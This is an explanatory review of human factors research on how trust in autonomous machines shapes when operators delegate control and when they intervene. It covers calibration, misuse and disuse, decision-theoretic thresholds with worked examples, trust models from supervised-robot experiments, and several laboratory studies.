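# How trust in autonomous machines affects when people hand over control and when they take it back

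## Trust, delegation and intervention: the basic concepts

Autopilots, driver-assistance systems, industrial controllers and uncrewed boats do tasks that people once did by hand. People who work with these machines still decide whether to let the machine act and whether to step in once it is acting. In either case, they can leave control with a machine that is about to fail or keep control from one that would have done better. Since the 1970s, researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) have asked how much trust explains these choices.

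Suppose an operator on shore is supervising an uncrewed survey boat, which can steer around other vessels by itself or follow the operator's joystick. When a ferry appears on a converging course, the operator could steer clear by hand but leaves the boat's software in control. This is delegation, which means choosing to let a machine do a task that one could do oneself. Thirty seconds later, the boat begins to turn left, but the operator would have slowed down instead. The operator can let the turn continue or take over with the joystick. Taking over would be an intervention, which means overriding a machine or taking back control while it is acting.

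Whether the operator chooses well depends on how the boat and the operator would each handle the ferry.

| | The machine has the better expected result | The person has the better expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The person leaves control with the machine | Right delegation | Over-delegation |
| The person keeps or takes back control | Under-delegation | Right retention of control |

An expected result is an average over the ways the encounter could unfold, weighted by how likely each one is. A single collision or lucky escape therefore does not prove whether the operator over-delegated. The better choice can also change during an encounter. If the boat turns towards the ferry, an operator who was right to delegate at the start may be right to intervene half a minute later.

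Much recent research scores people case by case instead. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of people who made decisions with advice from AI. Ten of the studies counted a person as over-relying when they accepted wrong advice and as under-relying when they rejected right advice. Another ten used a narrower scheme that excludes cases where the person's own first answer matched the advice, because agreement in those cases doesn't show whether the person can tell good advice from bad. Likewise, if the boat and the operator would both have passed safely in the ferry encounter, neither choice was an error, and the encounter doesn't test the operator's judgement. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) puts such cases, where the advice is about as good as the person's own answer, in a separate row of its grid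 of outcomes. In advice studies, however, the person always makes the final decision, whereas an operator who delegates lets the machine act.

### Trust as an attitude

The usual definition of trust in this field comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that drew on research into trust between people and trust in machines. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve that person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm.

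Earlier writers variously defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or the vulnerable position people are in after they act. Lee and See sort out the disagreement with a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. In the harbour, the operator believes that the boat has safely passed its last twenty ferries, feels comfortable leaving it in charge, plans to do so for this crossing, and keeps both hands off the joystick. Trust is the feeling of comfort, which is an attitude. Reliance is the behaviour of keeping hands off the joystick and, more generally, of letting the machine's action or output replace one's own.

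Separating the attitude of trust from the act of delegation matters because other factors also influence the act. As Lee and See note, operators may trust the automation and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence (a person's estimate of how well they would do the task by hand) also affect the decision. An operator watching three boats may leave one alone because they are busy, even if they don't trust it much. A researcher who took this as proof of trust would mistake an effect of workload for an effect of trust. Defining delegation as trust would also make it impossible to test whether trust causes delegation. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) likewise treats overreliance as an action, and lists saving time and exploring what a system can do among the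 motives that influence reliance alongside trust.

Researchers often blur the distinction between trust and reliance when they measure them. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that studies assess well-judged trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow a machine's predictions. Questionnaires measure trust more directly, but Ranes, Vogl and Atchley found in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (2025) that the scores may not predict behaviour. Chiou and Lee (2021) argue in *Trusting Automation* that more capable automation and flatter organisations call for a reframing of trust in automation, though Ranes and colleagues still use the 2004 definition.

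### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Both strong and weak trust in a machine can be appropriate, depending on how well the machine performs.

Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the machine can do. Lee and See show it on a graph, with the machine's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability on the diagonal, exceeds it above the diagonal (overtrust) and falls short of it below (distrust). One of their examples of misplaced trust is the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

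Resolution is how far trust changes when capability changes. If a software update raises the survey boat's reliability (the share of cases it handles correctly) from 80% to 98%, an operator whose trust hardly changes has poor resolution. That operator may be well calibrated before the update or after it, but not both.

Specificity is how closely a person's trust matches the machine's reliability at each function and at each moment. The boat's radar might detect ferries well and kayaks badly. An operator with high functional specificity leaves the boat in control around ferries and takes over when kayaks appear. Temporal specificity means that trust follows changes in reliability over time. If heavy rain blocks the boat's camera for ten minutes, trust should fall for those ten minutes and then recover. Low specificity can lead to poor decisions even when a person's overall opinion of the machine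 is accurate. An operator who gives the boat the same middling trust everywhere may delegate too much around kayaks and too little around ferries.

People need information about a machine to adjust their trust in it, and Lee and See sort this information into three kinds. Performance is what the machine does, such as its record with ferries. Process is how it works, such as the rules its software uses to choose a turn. Purpose is why the designers built it. An operator who knows the purpose can judge whether the designers intended the present use, since software for open water may do poorly in a crowded harbour. Trust tends to be more volatile when it rests on only one of these kinds of information than when it rests on several.

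A general inclination to trust machines differs from trust in a particular machine, and it does not necessarily lead people into error. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that measured people's tendency to be complacent about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on this measure detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest, as a hypothesis for further study, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using.

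Trust that matches a machine's ability does not guarantee a good decision about whether to delegate. That decision also depends on how the machine compares with the person, and on how serious each kind of failure would be. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) predicted that people's use of an automated aid would depend on the difference between its reliability and that of manual operation. An operator who knows exactly how good an autonomous boat is can still delegate too little if they overrate their own steering.

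### Misuse and disuse

Over-delegation and under-delegation are close to what in 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called misuse, or overreliance on automation, and disuse, its neglect or underuse. The Royal Majesty is a case of misuse. As an example of disuse, Lee and See point to paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the equipment's potential benefits. Parasuraman and Riley also described abuse, in which designers automate functions, and managers install the result, without due regard for how people will perform. Abuse can lead operators to misuse or disuse automation.

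Misuse corresponds roughly to over-delegation and disuse to under-delegation, but the terms do not match exactly. In Lee and See's account, people who misuse automation violate its critical assumptions inadvertently, whereas an operator can over-delegate knowingly, out of fatigue or boredom. Misuse also includes poor monitoring. This is not itself a choice about control, but an operator who has stopped watching the boat will not see when to intervene and so leaves it in control by default. Disuse suggests a machine standing idle, while under-delegation also includes taking the joystick when the boat is halfway through a good turn.

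Low trust is only one cause of these errors. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) traces both to bad choices between automatic and manual control. It identifies several causes of these choices, including failing to recognise that both options are available and misjudging how useful they are. An operator who has forgotten that the boat has an automatic mode will not use it, whatever they think of it.

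### Systems that warn, advise or act

A collision avoidance system detects a coming collision and then warns the operator, advises a manoeuvre or carries one out. Forward collision warning in a car only warns, leaving the driver to brake. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System in airliners can advise a climb or a descent, which the pilots normally fly by hand. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if the driver has not done so, or adds force if the driver is already braking, as defined in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, a rule from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA.

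One vehicle may combine these functions. Transport Canada, the Canadian transport department, describes cars that first warn the driver and then brake if the driver does not react in time. Drivers delegate much less to such a car than the harbour operator delegates to the boat. NHTSA tells them that they must steer, brake and accelerate themselves, with the system giving only momentary help. They can choose whether to keep the system switched on and whether to override it when it brakes. A system that only warns performs no manoeuvre to override, so the question is how the driver responds to the warning or to its absence.

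### False alarms, misses and the two meanings of "reliance"

A false alarm is a warning or evasive action when there is no danger. A miss is a failure to warn or take evasive action when there is danger. Designers usually have to accept more of one to get less of the other, because a system that responds to slight evidence produces more false alarms, and one that waits for strong evidence produces more misses (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, 2006).

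People respond to a warning system both when it sounds and when it is silent. This distinction comes from Meyer's 2004 article *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance means doing what the warning calls for when it sounds, as when a driver brakes at an alert. Reliance on silence means not checking or acting while the system is silent, as when a driver adjusts the radio because no alert has sounded.

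In principle these responses should depend on different properties of the system, as Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler set out in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*. Compliance should depend on the probability that danger is present given an alert, which statisticians call the positive predictive value (PPV). Reliance on silence should depend on the probability that there is no danger given silence, the negative predictive value (NPV). Let *p* be the share of encounters that are dangerous, *H* the share of dangerous encounters that trigger an alert, and *F* the share of harmless encounters that trigger one. Bayes' theorem then gives:

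PPV = *pH* / [*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*]

NPV = (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*) / [(1 − *p*)(1 − *F*) + *p*(1 − *H*)]

The two values can differ widely. Suppose 100 of 100,000 encounters are dangerous, and a system handles 99% of the dangerous ones and 99% of the harmless ones correctly. It sounds an alert in 99 dangerous encounters and 999 harmless ones, so only 99 of its 1,098 alerts, or 9%, are genuine. It stays silent in the other 98,902 encounters, only one of which is dangerous. Neither figure matches the system's 99% reliability, and a person with well-judged trust would rely on its silence far more than on its alerts. Even so, braking at every alert might be sensible if braking does little harm and a collision does a great deal.

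Even good equipment produces this pattern when the danger is rare. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and say these often arise because whoever set the trade-off between false alarms and misses did not account for how rare the danger is.

Researchers who study warnings usually shorten "reliance on silence" to "reliance", which can be confused with the general sense that Lee and See use. Ranes and colleagues, for example, measured reliance as the time that pilots kept automation engaged, and used "compliance" for switching it on after a prompt. A report that false alarms reduce reliance could therefore mean that drivers look at the road more between alerts, which might improve safety, or that they turn the system off, which might reduce it.

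### What automation leaves to people

Delegating control also makes people less prepared to take it back. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, drew on process plants and flight decks to argue that automation leaves people the rare, hard cases while taking away the practice that would prepare them. Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. Operators who only monitor also lose track of the current situation. Those about to run a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, but an emergency leaves no time for this. When a person has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the job demands more skill than usual.

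Delegation can become the better choice partly because earlier delegation has made the person worse at the task. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless management was present. This may have been under-delegation if each shift is judged separately. Bainbridge relates it to the importance of skill to the individual, because operators who keep their skill know they can take over when they have to.

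## Theory: when handing over or stepping in is the better choice

In decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, the better choice is the one with the smaller expected loss. Expected loss is the average of the losses from each possible outcome, weighted by how likely each outcome is. An operator can compare expected losses to decide whether to hand an encounter to the survey boat and whether to take it back later.

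### The delegation rule

Let *p*ₘ be the probability that the machine gets through an encounter safely, and *p*ₕ the probability that the operator would do so by hand. Let *L* be the loss from a collision, and *w* the burden of manual control, which includes effort and lost attention to other work. The operator bears this burden whether or not anything goes wrong.

If the operator delegates, the expected loss is (1 − *p*ₘ)*L*. If they steer by hand, it is (1 − *p*ₕ)*L* + *w*. Delegation has the smaller expected loss when:

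*p*ₘ > *p*ₕ − *w*/*L*

If a collision is a loss of 100 units, the effort of manual control is a loss of 2, and the operator succeeds 94% of the time, then steering by hand has an expected loss of 6 + 2 = 8. The machine is the better choice only if it succeeds more than 92% of the time. The operator should refuse a machine that succeeds 90% of the time, because its expected loss is 10. They should accept one that succeeds 93% of the time, even though it is slightly worse at the task than they are, because its expected loss is 7: the extra risk adds 1 unit, but handing over saves 2 units of effort.

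Effort matters less as the stakes rise. If the loss from a collision were 1,000 units, the threshold would be 0.938 and the operator should refuse the 93% machine as well. For an operator watching three boats, *w* might be 6, which lowers the original threshold to 0.88 and makes even the 90% machine worth using. The rule assumes that the loss from a collision is the same whether the operator or the machine causes it. If the machine tends to hit things at full speed, raising the loss to 150 per collision, the 93% machine has an expected loss of 10.5 and is no longer the better choice.

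A single success rate does not distinguish misses from false alarms. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a criterion for choosing between a person and a machine that accounts for both, as well as the gains and losses from each decision and how often failures occur. Suppose the boat misses 1% of dangerous encounters and swerves needlessly in 5% of harmless ones, while the operator misses 10% and swerves needlessly in 1%. A miss counts as a loss of 100 and a needless swerve as a loss of 5. If 1% of encounters are dangerous, the boat's expected loss is about 0.26 per encounter and the operator's is about 0.15. If 10% are dangerous, the figures are about 0.33 and 1.05. With the same error rates, the operator should therefore steer where danger is rare, as in quiet water, and delegate where it is common, as in a crowded harbour.

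### How misjudgement produces each error

Operators do not know the true success rates, so they act on estimates. In this simple model, trust is the operator's estimate of *p*ₘ, and self-confidence is their estimate of *p*ₕ. Strictly, the estimate of *p*ₘ is a belief that underlies the attitude of trust. Misjudging either rate can produce either error, as the following cases show with the original costs.

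| True success rates | The operator's estimates | Result | Extra expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 0.90, operator 0.94 | Machine 0.95, operator 0.94 | Over-delegation from too much trust | 2 |
| Machine 0.93, operator 0.94 | Machine 0.90, operator 0.94 | Under-delegation from too little trust | 1 |
| Machine 0.90, operator 0.94 | Machine 0.90, operator 0.91 | Over-delegation from too little self-confidence | 2 |
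| Machine 0.93, operator 0.94 | Machine 0.93, operator 0.97 | Under-delegation from too much self-confidence | 1 |

An operator with poorly calibrated trust can still make the right choice. Someone who thinks a machine succeeds 93% of the time, when it actually succeeds 99% of the time, will still delegate to it. Someone who overrates both the machine and themselves by three percentage points will also choose correctly, because only the difference between the two estimates matters. Mistakes are easiest to make when the machine's success rate is close to the threshold, but these mistakes add little loss. Delegating to a machine that succeeds only 70% of the time adds 22 units of loss.

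*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) cites earlier experiments in which people used automation when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control otherwise. This matches the delegation rule with *w* set to zero. According to the paper, trust and self-confidence are probably not independent, because self-confidence is closely related to ability. One bad manual pass could therefore change both an operator's self-confidence and their trust in the boat.

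### The intervention rule

Once the boat is acting, what it is doing now matters more than its average success rate. Let *q* be the probability that the boat is failing, meaning it will cause a collision unless someone steps in. Let *s* be the chance that stepping in prevents that collision, and *C* the harm from a needless intervention, such as a delay or a sudden stop.

Leaving the machine alone has an expected loss of *qL*. Stepping in has an expected loss of *q*(1 − *s*)*L* + (1 − *q*)*C*, because the rescue may fail and the intervention may be needless. The operator should step in, if the only alternative is to leave the machine alone for good, when:

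*q* > *C*/(*C* + *sL*)

With *C* = 5 and *L* = 100, an operator who has a 90% chance of preventing the collision should step in once the probability of failure exceeds about 0.05. If that chance is only 20%, the threshold rises to 0.20. At a failure probability of 0.10, the operator should therefore take over the boat in the first situation but leave it alone in the second.

Because these thresholds are low, most interventions turn out to be unnecessary, even when stepping in was the right choice. An operator who always steps in at a failure probability of 0.06 will interrupt a working boat about 94 times out of 100. Avoiding the other six failures justifies those interruptions, though someone reviewing the logs might conclude that the operator distrusted the boat too much.

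Taking over can also cause accidents. If one needless takeover in twenty caused a collision, *C* would rise from 5 to 10, and the threshold at a 90% chance of rescue would rise to 0.10. The loss of manual skill that Bainbridge described makes such accidents more likely and rescues less likely. An operator who is out of practice should therefore require stronger evidence before stepping in.

Whether to delegate also depends on whether the operator can intervene later. The 90% machine was a bad choice if the operator could not intervene. Suppose instead that the operator watches the machine and corrects half of its failures, and that watching adds 1 unit of loss. The total expected loss falls from 10 to 6, which beats manual control as long as needless interventions add less than 2. If the operator stops watching, the expected loss returns to 10 and delegating is again the wrong choice.

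### The dilemma of waiting

An operator who is unsure about the boat's turn can also watch for a few more seconds. The evidence improves with time, but the ferry gets closer and the chance of rescue falls.

If there is a 10% chance that the boat is failing and a 90% chance of rescuing it if so, stepping in now has an expected loss of 5.5, with 1 from failed rescues and 4.5 from needless interventions. Suppose five more seconds would show for certain whether the boat was failing. Waiting would prevent needless interventions but reduce the chance of rescue. If that chance fell to 50%, waiting would have an expected loss of 5 and would be slightly better. At 20%, the loss would be 8, so stepping in at once would be better. The two choices break even at 45%. Real evidence is rarely so conclusive, which makes waiting less attractive than in this example.

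The threshold in the intervention rule is therefore a minimum. Below it, stepping in now is worse than never stepping in, so the operator should keep watching. Above it, the operator still has to weigh the information a short delay would bring against the lost chance of rescue.

Designers of warning systems have a similar problem. Jones notes in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* that an earlier alert gives a driver more time to avoid a hazard but is more likely to be unnecessary, because a sensor was wrong or the hazard would have gone away by itself.

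When time is very short, it may be better for the computer to decide than the person. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes a mathematical analysis of engine failure during take-off. Pilots should abort the take-off if the aircraft is below a critical speed, called V1, and continue if it has reached V1. They have only a second or two to recognise the alert, judge the situation and act, and the alert may be false. Inagaki calculated the expected loss after an alert and concluded that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have the final say. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1. Very close to V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, the better choice depends on the circumstances.

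Psychologists use evidence accumulation models to study how people actually time such decisions. In a common version, a running total of evidence, *D*, changes according to d*D* = *v* d*t* + *σ* d*W*, where *v* is the average rate at which evidence builds up and *σ* d*W* is random noise. The person acts when the total reaches a boundary. For a driver behind a slowing car, the evidence might be how quickly the car's image expands.

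*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 publications that applied evidence accumulation models to traffic. Several comparisons suggested that these models describe the timing of responses better than models that use a fixed delay or a threshold on the evidence at a single moment, although other kinds of model sometimes did as well or better. Ten publications tried a boundary, the amount of evidence needed to act, that falls during the decision as time runs out, and support for this was mixed. In one study of left turns, only a model with a falling boundary reproduced the pattern of response times. For overtaking, researchers who had first used falling boundaries later found that a fixed one fitted about as well. A falling boundary can also be hard to distinguish from evidence that gains weight over time.

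How people should respond to time pressure depends on how the chance of rescue changes. A falling boundary makes sense if rescue stays equally likely until a sharp deadline, because the person can wait for strong evidence at first and accept weaker evidence near the end. If the chance of rescue falls gradually, the intervention rule implies that the minimum probability of failure that justifies stepping in should rise.

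Bontje and colleagues excluded decisions to take over from automation, but *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (2024) fitted an accumulation model to such decisions in a driving simulator. Takeovers surged 30 to 50 seconds into the drive, while the vehicles were recovering from a disturbance the experimenters had created. The model weighted different sources of evidence, and the estimates of these weights were strongly negatively correlated. This may mean that drivers relied mostly on one source, or that the data could not separate the sources.

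### Why ignoring some alarms can be rational

Danger is more likely when an alarm sounds, but not always likely enough to justify action. Suppose that 1% of encounters are dangerous and that a warning system sounds in 95% of those and in 5% of harmless ones. In 10,000 encounters, it sounds in 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and in 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, about 16%, occur in dangerous encounters. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* describes the same problem in cars.

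Whether an operator should act on an alarm that is 16% likely to be real depends on the intervention threshold. With the earlier costs and a 90% chance of rescue, the threshold is 0.05, so the operator should intervene even though five out of six alarms are false. If the chance of rescue is only 20%, the threshold rises to 0.20 and the operator should leave the machine alone. Even with a 90% chance of rescue, the operator should ignore the alarm if a needless intervention costs more than about 17 units.

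People can often check an alarm against what they see. Suppose the operator looks up and sees the ferry turning away, which happens in 80% of harmless encounters but only 10% of dangerous ones. If this observation and the alarm are independent evidence, the probability of danger falls from 16% to a little over 2%, and the operator should ignore the alarm. If the ferry is still coming straight on, the operator should act. An operator who ignores many alarms may therefore be using the system well, provided that what they see shows those alarms are probably false.

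### Trust as a hidden state

The delegation rule treats the operator's estimate of the machine as fixed, but experience changes it. Lee and See drew this process as a loop in which information about the machine shapes trust, trust influences reliance, and what the machine does next provides new information. Engineers have turned this loop into equations so that a robot can predict when its supervisor will take over. They treat trust as a hidden state, which they can't observe directly and must infer from ratings or behaviour.

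In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024) asked 11 students to supervise a simulated robot that took items from grocery shelves. In each of 60 trials, the robot either tried to collect an item or asked for help. If it tried, the supervisor could let it continue or take over with a joystick. The robot succeeded in 96% of its attempts at easy items and 75% at hard ones, where an obstacle blocked its direct path. Supervisors also had to keep a cursor inside a moving ball. After every trial, they rated their trust on an 11-point scale.

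The model updates trust after each trial:

*T*ₜ₊₁ = 0.92*T*ₜ + *b* + noise

Here *T*ₜ is trust before the trial, and *b* is a number that Mangalindan and Srivastava estimated separately for each kind of event. The predicted changes in the table come from putting these estimates into the equation and leaving out the noise.

| Event | Fitted *b* | Change if trust is 7 | Change if trust is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
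| Success, easy item | +0.76 | +0.20 | +0.44 |
| Success, hard item | +0.78 | +0.22 | +0.46 |
| Failure, easy item | −0.38 | −0.94 | −0.70 |
| Failure, hard item | −0.43 | −0.99 | −0.75 |
| Robot asks for help, easy item | +0.26 | −0.30 | −0.06 |
| Robot asks for help, hard item | +0.52 | −0.04 | +0.20 |
| Supervisor interrupts | −0.12 | −0.68 | −0.44 |

The value of *b* is positive for successes and negative for failures and interruptions. The model also removes 8% of existing trust at every step, so trust rises only when *b* is larger than that loss. At a trust level of 7, *b* has to exceed 0.56. Mangalindan and Srivastava conclude that asking for help can repair and increase trust. In their equation, this is true for hard items only when trust is below 6.5, and for easy items only when it is below 3.25. The 8% loss also makes high trust easier to lose than to regain. A supervisor at 7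 who sees a failure on a hard item drops to about 6, and it takes four successes on hard items to bring them back.

A further equation links trust to behaviour. When the robot tries to collect an item by itself, the probability that the supervisor lets it continue is:

P(rely) = 1/(1 + e^−(*a*·*T* + *g*·*G* + *k*))

*G* measures the supervisor's engagement in the ball-tracking task, from 0 to 10. For hard items, the fitted values are *a* = 0.20, *g* = 0.40 and *k* = −2.7. With engagement at 8, raising trust from 3 to 7 increases the probability of reliance from 75% to 87%. If trust stays at 7 but engagement drops to 4, the probability falls to 57%. For easy items, the probability stays close to 100% whatever the level of trust. Trust made less difference than the item's difficulty or the supervisor's engagement in the ball-tracking task. In an earlier version of the experiment without that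 task, supervisors interrupted the robot 17% of the time, compared with about 10% in this version.

Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, used a similar shelf task but modelled trust as either high or low. They fitted the model to the behaviour of 33 people, without trust ratings. In hard trials, supervisors let the robot continue with probability 0.94 in the high-trust state and 0.43 in the low-trust state. In easy trials, the probabilities were 1.00 and 0.97.

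In the model, a supervisor with high trust has a 33% chance of moving to low trust after the robot fails on a hard item, and a supervisor with low trust has a 64% chance of moving to high trust after it succeeds on one. Success on an easy item does not restore trust. The chance that a supervisor has high trust at the start is 82%. One failure on a hard item would lower this to about 57%, and would lower the predicted chance that the supervisor relies on the robot at the next hard item from 85% to 72%.

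The estimates for low trust are much less certain than those for high trust, because supervisors seldom had low trust. When the robot asked for help with a hard item, the estimated chance of moving from low to high trust was 0.13, with a standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) of 0.17, which is compatible with no effect. The model also gives a 0.12 chance that trust recovers after the robot fails, which is hard to believe, but the standard error of that estimate is 0.30.

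The model of trust in this experiment predicts when supervisors interrupt the robot, but it cannot by itself identify which decisions were bad. Supervisors gained 3 points if they let the robot continue and it succeeded, lost 4 if it failed, and scored 0 if they interrupted. Letting it continue was therefore the better choice whenever its chance of success exceeded 4/7, or about 57%. The robot succeeded on 75% of hard items, yet supervisors interrupted about 18% of those attempts. By the score alone, these interruptions were under-delegation unless the supervisor had seen signs that the particular attempt was likely to fail.

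Mangalindan and colleagues then used the model to control the robot, which asked for help with hard items when the estimated probability of high trust was 0.73 or lower. With 18 new participants, the median score was 84, compared with 69 for a robot that never asked for help. This is good evidence that asking at selected moments improves teamwork, but weaker evidence that the robot was tracking trust, because the experiment did not include a robot that asked equally often at random.

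### What the models assume and cannot identify

Both supervised-robot models apply the same equations to everyone. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, tested this assumption with 51 people who supervised a simulated team of robots searching for survivors. Their model lets trust respond differently depending on whether the robots have recently found survivors faster or slower than their long-term average. For about 59% of people, trust rose and fell at similar speeds. Another 33% lost trust quickly and regained it slowly, and 8% showed the opposite pattern. A single set of equations can fit the average across these groups but describe many of the people in them poorly.

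For the people who were quick to lose trust, the fitted effect of performance is negative, so the model predicts slightly lower trust when performance is better. This seems more likely to reflect a general drift during the session than suspicion caused by success.

Other assumptions concern what counts as a good or bad experience. Mangalindan and colleagues counted every interruption as a bad experience because they assumed the supervisor must have expected a failure. Their model therefore cannot show whether interrupting changes trust in some other way. Mangalindan and Srivastava instead estimated the effect of interruptions from their data, but cause and effect remain difficult to separate. Average trust was lower after an interruption (6.2) than after a failure (6.6), yet the fitted effect of an interruption is smaller than that of a failure. This is probably because people who interrupted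 already had low trust. These people also never found out whether the robot would have succeeded, so a supervisor who often interrupts gets little evidence that could change their mind.

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) extends this approach to what a robot says after a failure. Its hidden-state model uses the robot's performance and its apologies, promises, explanations and denials as inputs. As in the shelf experiments, calling the hidden state "trust" requires evidence beyond the model's ability to predict behaviour. Mangalindan and colleagues compared the model's estimates with questionnaire answers and found that the estimated probability of high trust rose with reported trust. However, nobody chose the three lowest ratings, so the comparison provides little evidence about real distrust.

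Agreement with ratings also does not rule out other explanations. In the delegation rule, a person's choice depends on the machine's estimated success rate, their own estimated success rate, the effort of manual control and how bad a collision would be. A supervisor who takes over more often after a failure may have lowered their estimate of the robot's success rate, but they may also have become more confident with the joystick or more worried about the consequences of a failure. Any of these changes could produce the same sequence of interruptions, and neither supervised-robot model includes self-confidence. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to measure or vary each factor separately.

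## Laboratory experiments in which people choose manual or automatic control

### The pasteurisation plant

Much of the early evidence on trust and control comes from a computer simulation of a dairy plant. The operator pumps raw milk through a heater and must get it hot enough without overheating it. They can set the pumps and heater by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. The software produces the faults, so the experimenter can decide when a controller fails and by how much, then see how the operator's trust and choice of control change.

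*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reported two experiments with such a plant. Operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered it, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to separate components. By analogy, an operator who sees the survey boat's autopilot hold speed badly might start to doubt its steering, but not the radar.

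Operators used the automation they trusted and switched to manual control when they distrusted it. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, a doctoral thesis by Patton (2023), reports a correlation of 0.71 between trust and use in the second experiment and describes it as unusually large. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) Operators also monitored automation less when they trusted it more, so the trust that leads people to delegate may also make them slower to notice a failure.

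Later experiments with the plant also measured operators' confidence in their own manual control. Lee's 1992 thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, supervised by Moray, reported four experiments that tracked this self-confidence, trust in the automatic controllers, and whether operators used manual or automatic control. Lee and Moray also published papers on this work in 1992 and 1994. After a fault, trust fell over time and recovered gradually. Operators tended to use automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control otherwise, broadly in line with the delegation rule.

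Patton cites a 2000 experiment by Moray and colleagues in which the automation's reliability affected operators' trust in it but not their self-confidence. A more reliable controller may therefore do little to persuade an operator who is very sure of their own skill to hand over control.

Muir and Moray also concluded from the plant experiments that trust in a machine rests first on faith, then on dependability, and finally on predictability. Long, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, report that their earlier replication did not reproduce this sequence, and that dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. The undergraduates in the replication also used automatic control more than manual control, unlike the operators in the original experiments. How often people delegate can therefore differ between groups even when the task is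 nearly the same.

### Automation that people switch on themselves

Parasuraman and Riley warned that large differences between individuals make the use of automation hard to predict. These differences especially affect small experiments, and Patton points out that one early test of task difficulty had only 10 participants. Patton ran three larger experiments in which people worked both by hand and with automation before choosing between them. The automation only gave alerts or advice, so people who switched it on delegated less than they would by handing over the controls of a boat.

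In the first experiment, 155 undergraduates dispatched trucks from a simulated warehouse while matching the codes on packages. Each truck took 19 to 29 seconds to fill, and participants then had three seconds to dispatch it. They could switch on an alert that signaled when a truck was full. The alert was correct for 13 of 15 trucks, with one miss and one false alarm.

Patton made the matching task harder by using letters that looked alike. Accuracy fell from 93% to 81% on the packages and from 63% to 57% on the trucks. But participants used the alert about equally often in the easy and hard conditions (60% and 55%). Their confidence in dispatching trucks by hand barely changed either, so they may not have noticed they were doing worse.

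People who never used the alert trusted it less than the others did. They also had the most self-confidence, and those who used it at both opportunities had the least. However, Patton collected these ratings after participants had made their choice and worked with it. Someone who chose manual control might have reported more self-confidence to justify that choice, or because they had just practiced more.

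Participants who first did the task by hand were more likely to choose the alert than those who started with the alert. The gap between trust and self-confidence was about the same in both groups, so it does not explain the difference. Patton suggests that people may notice the benefit of automation more after working without it.

The second experiment made the automated task harder. Fifty-one people took part online, and Patton analysed the data from 50. Each participant steered a ship on a screen and tried to work out which of 5, 10, 15 or 20 other ships was hunting or shadowing it. An automated aid highlighted suspicious ships. By the end of a trial, it was highlighting the hostile ship 74% of the time on average, sometimes along with others.

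When Patton decided whether the aid was on, participants were right 26% of the time without it and 43% with it. The trials without the aid always came first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. When participants could choose, those who switched the aid on were right 47% of the time, compared with 19% for those who left it off. Many who left it off probably delegated too little, though they may also have differed from the others in skill or effort.

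Difficulty had at most a small effect on this choice. Use of the aid did not differ significantly across the four levels, but a separate comparison of the easiest and hardest levels found rates of 52% and 63%. People who did badly by hand were no more likely to use the aid. Patton regards the results for trust and self-confidence as support for the earlier findings, but this support is weak. Use had a correlation of 0.25 with trust and 0.27 with trust minus self-confidence, and neither was statistically significant.

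The third experiment used 2, 15 or 28 ships, and the analysis included data from 86 people. Patton tried to change how hard 15 ships seemed by first showing participants either 2 or 28, but both groups found 15 ships about equally hard. The actual number of ships did make a clear difference.

| Number of ships | Correct answers | Trials on which people chose the aid | Trust minus self-confidence |
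|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74% | 45% | −0.11 |
| 15 | 56% | 78% | 0.97 |
| 28 | 49% | 83% | 1.18 |

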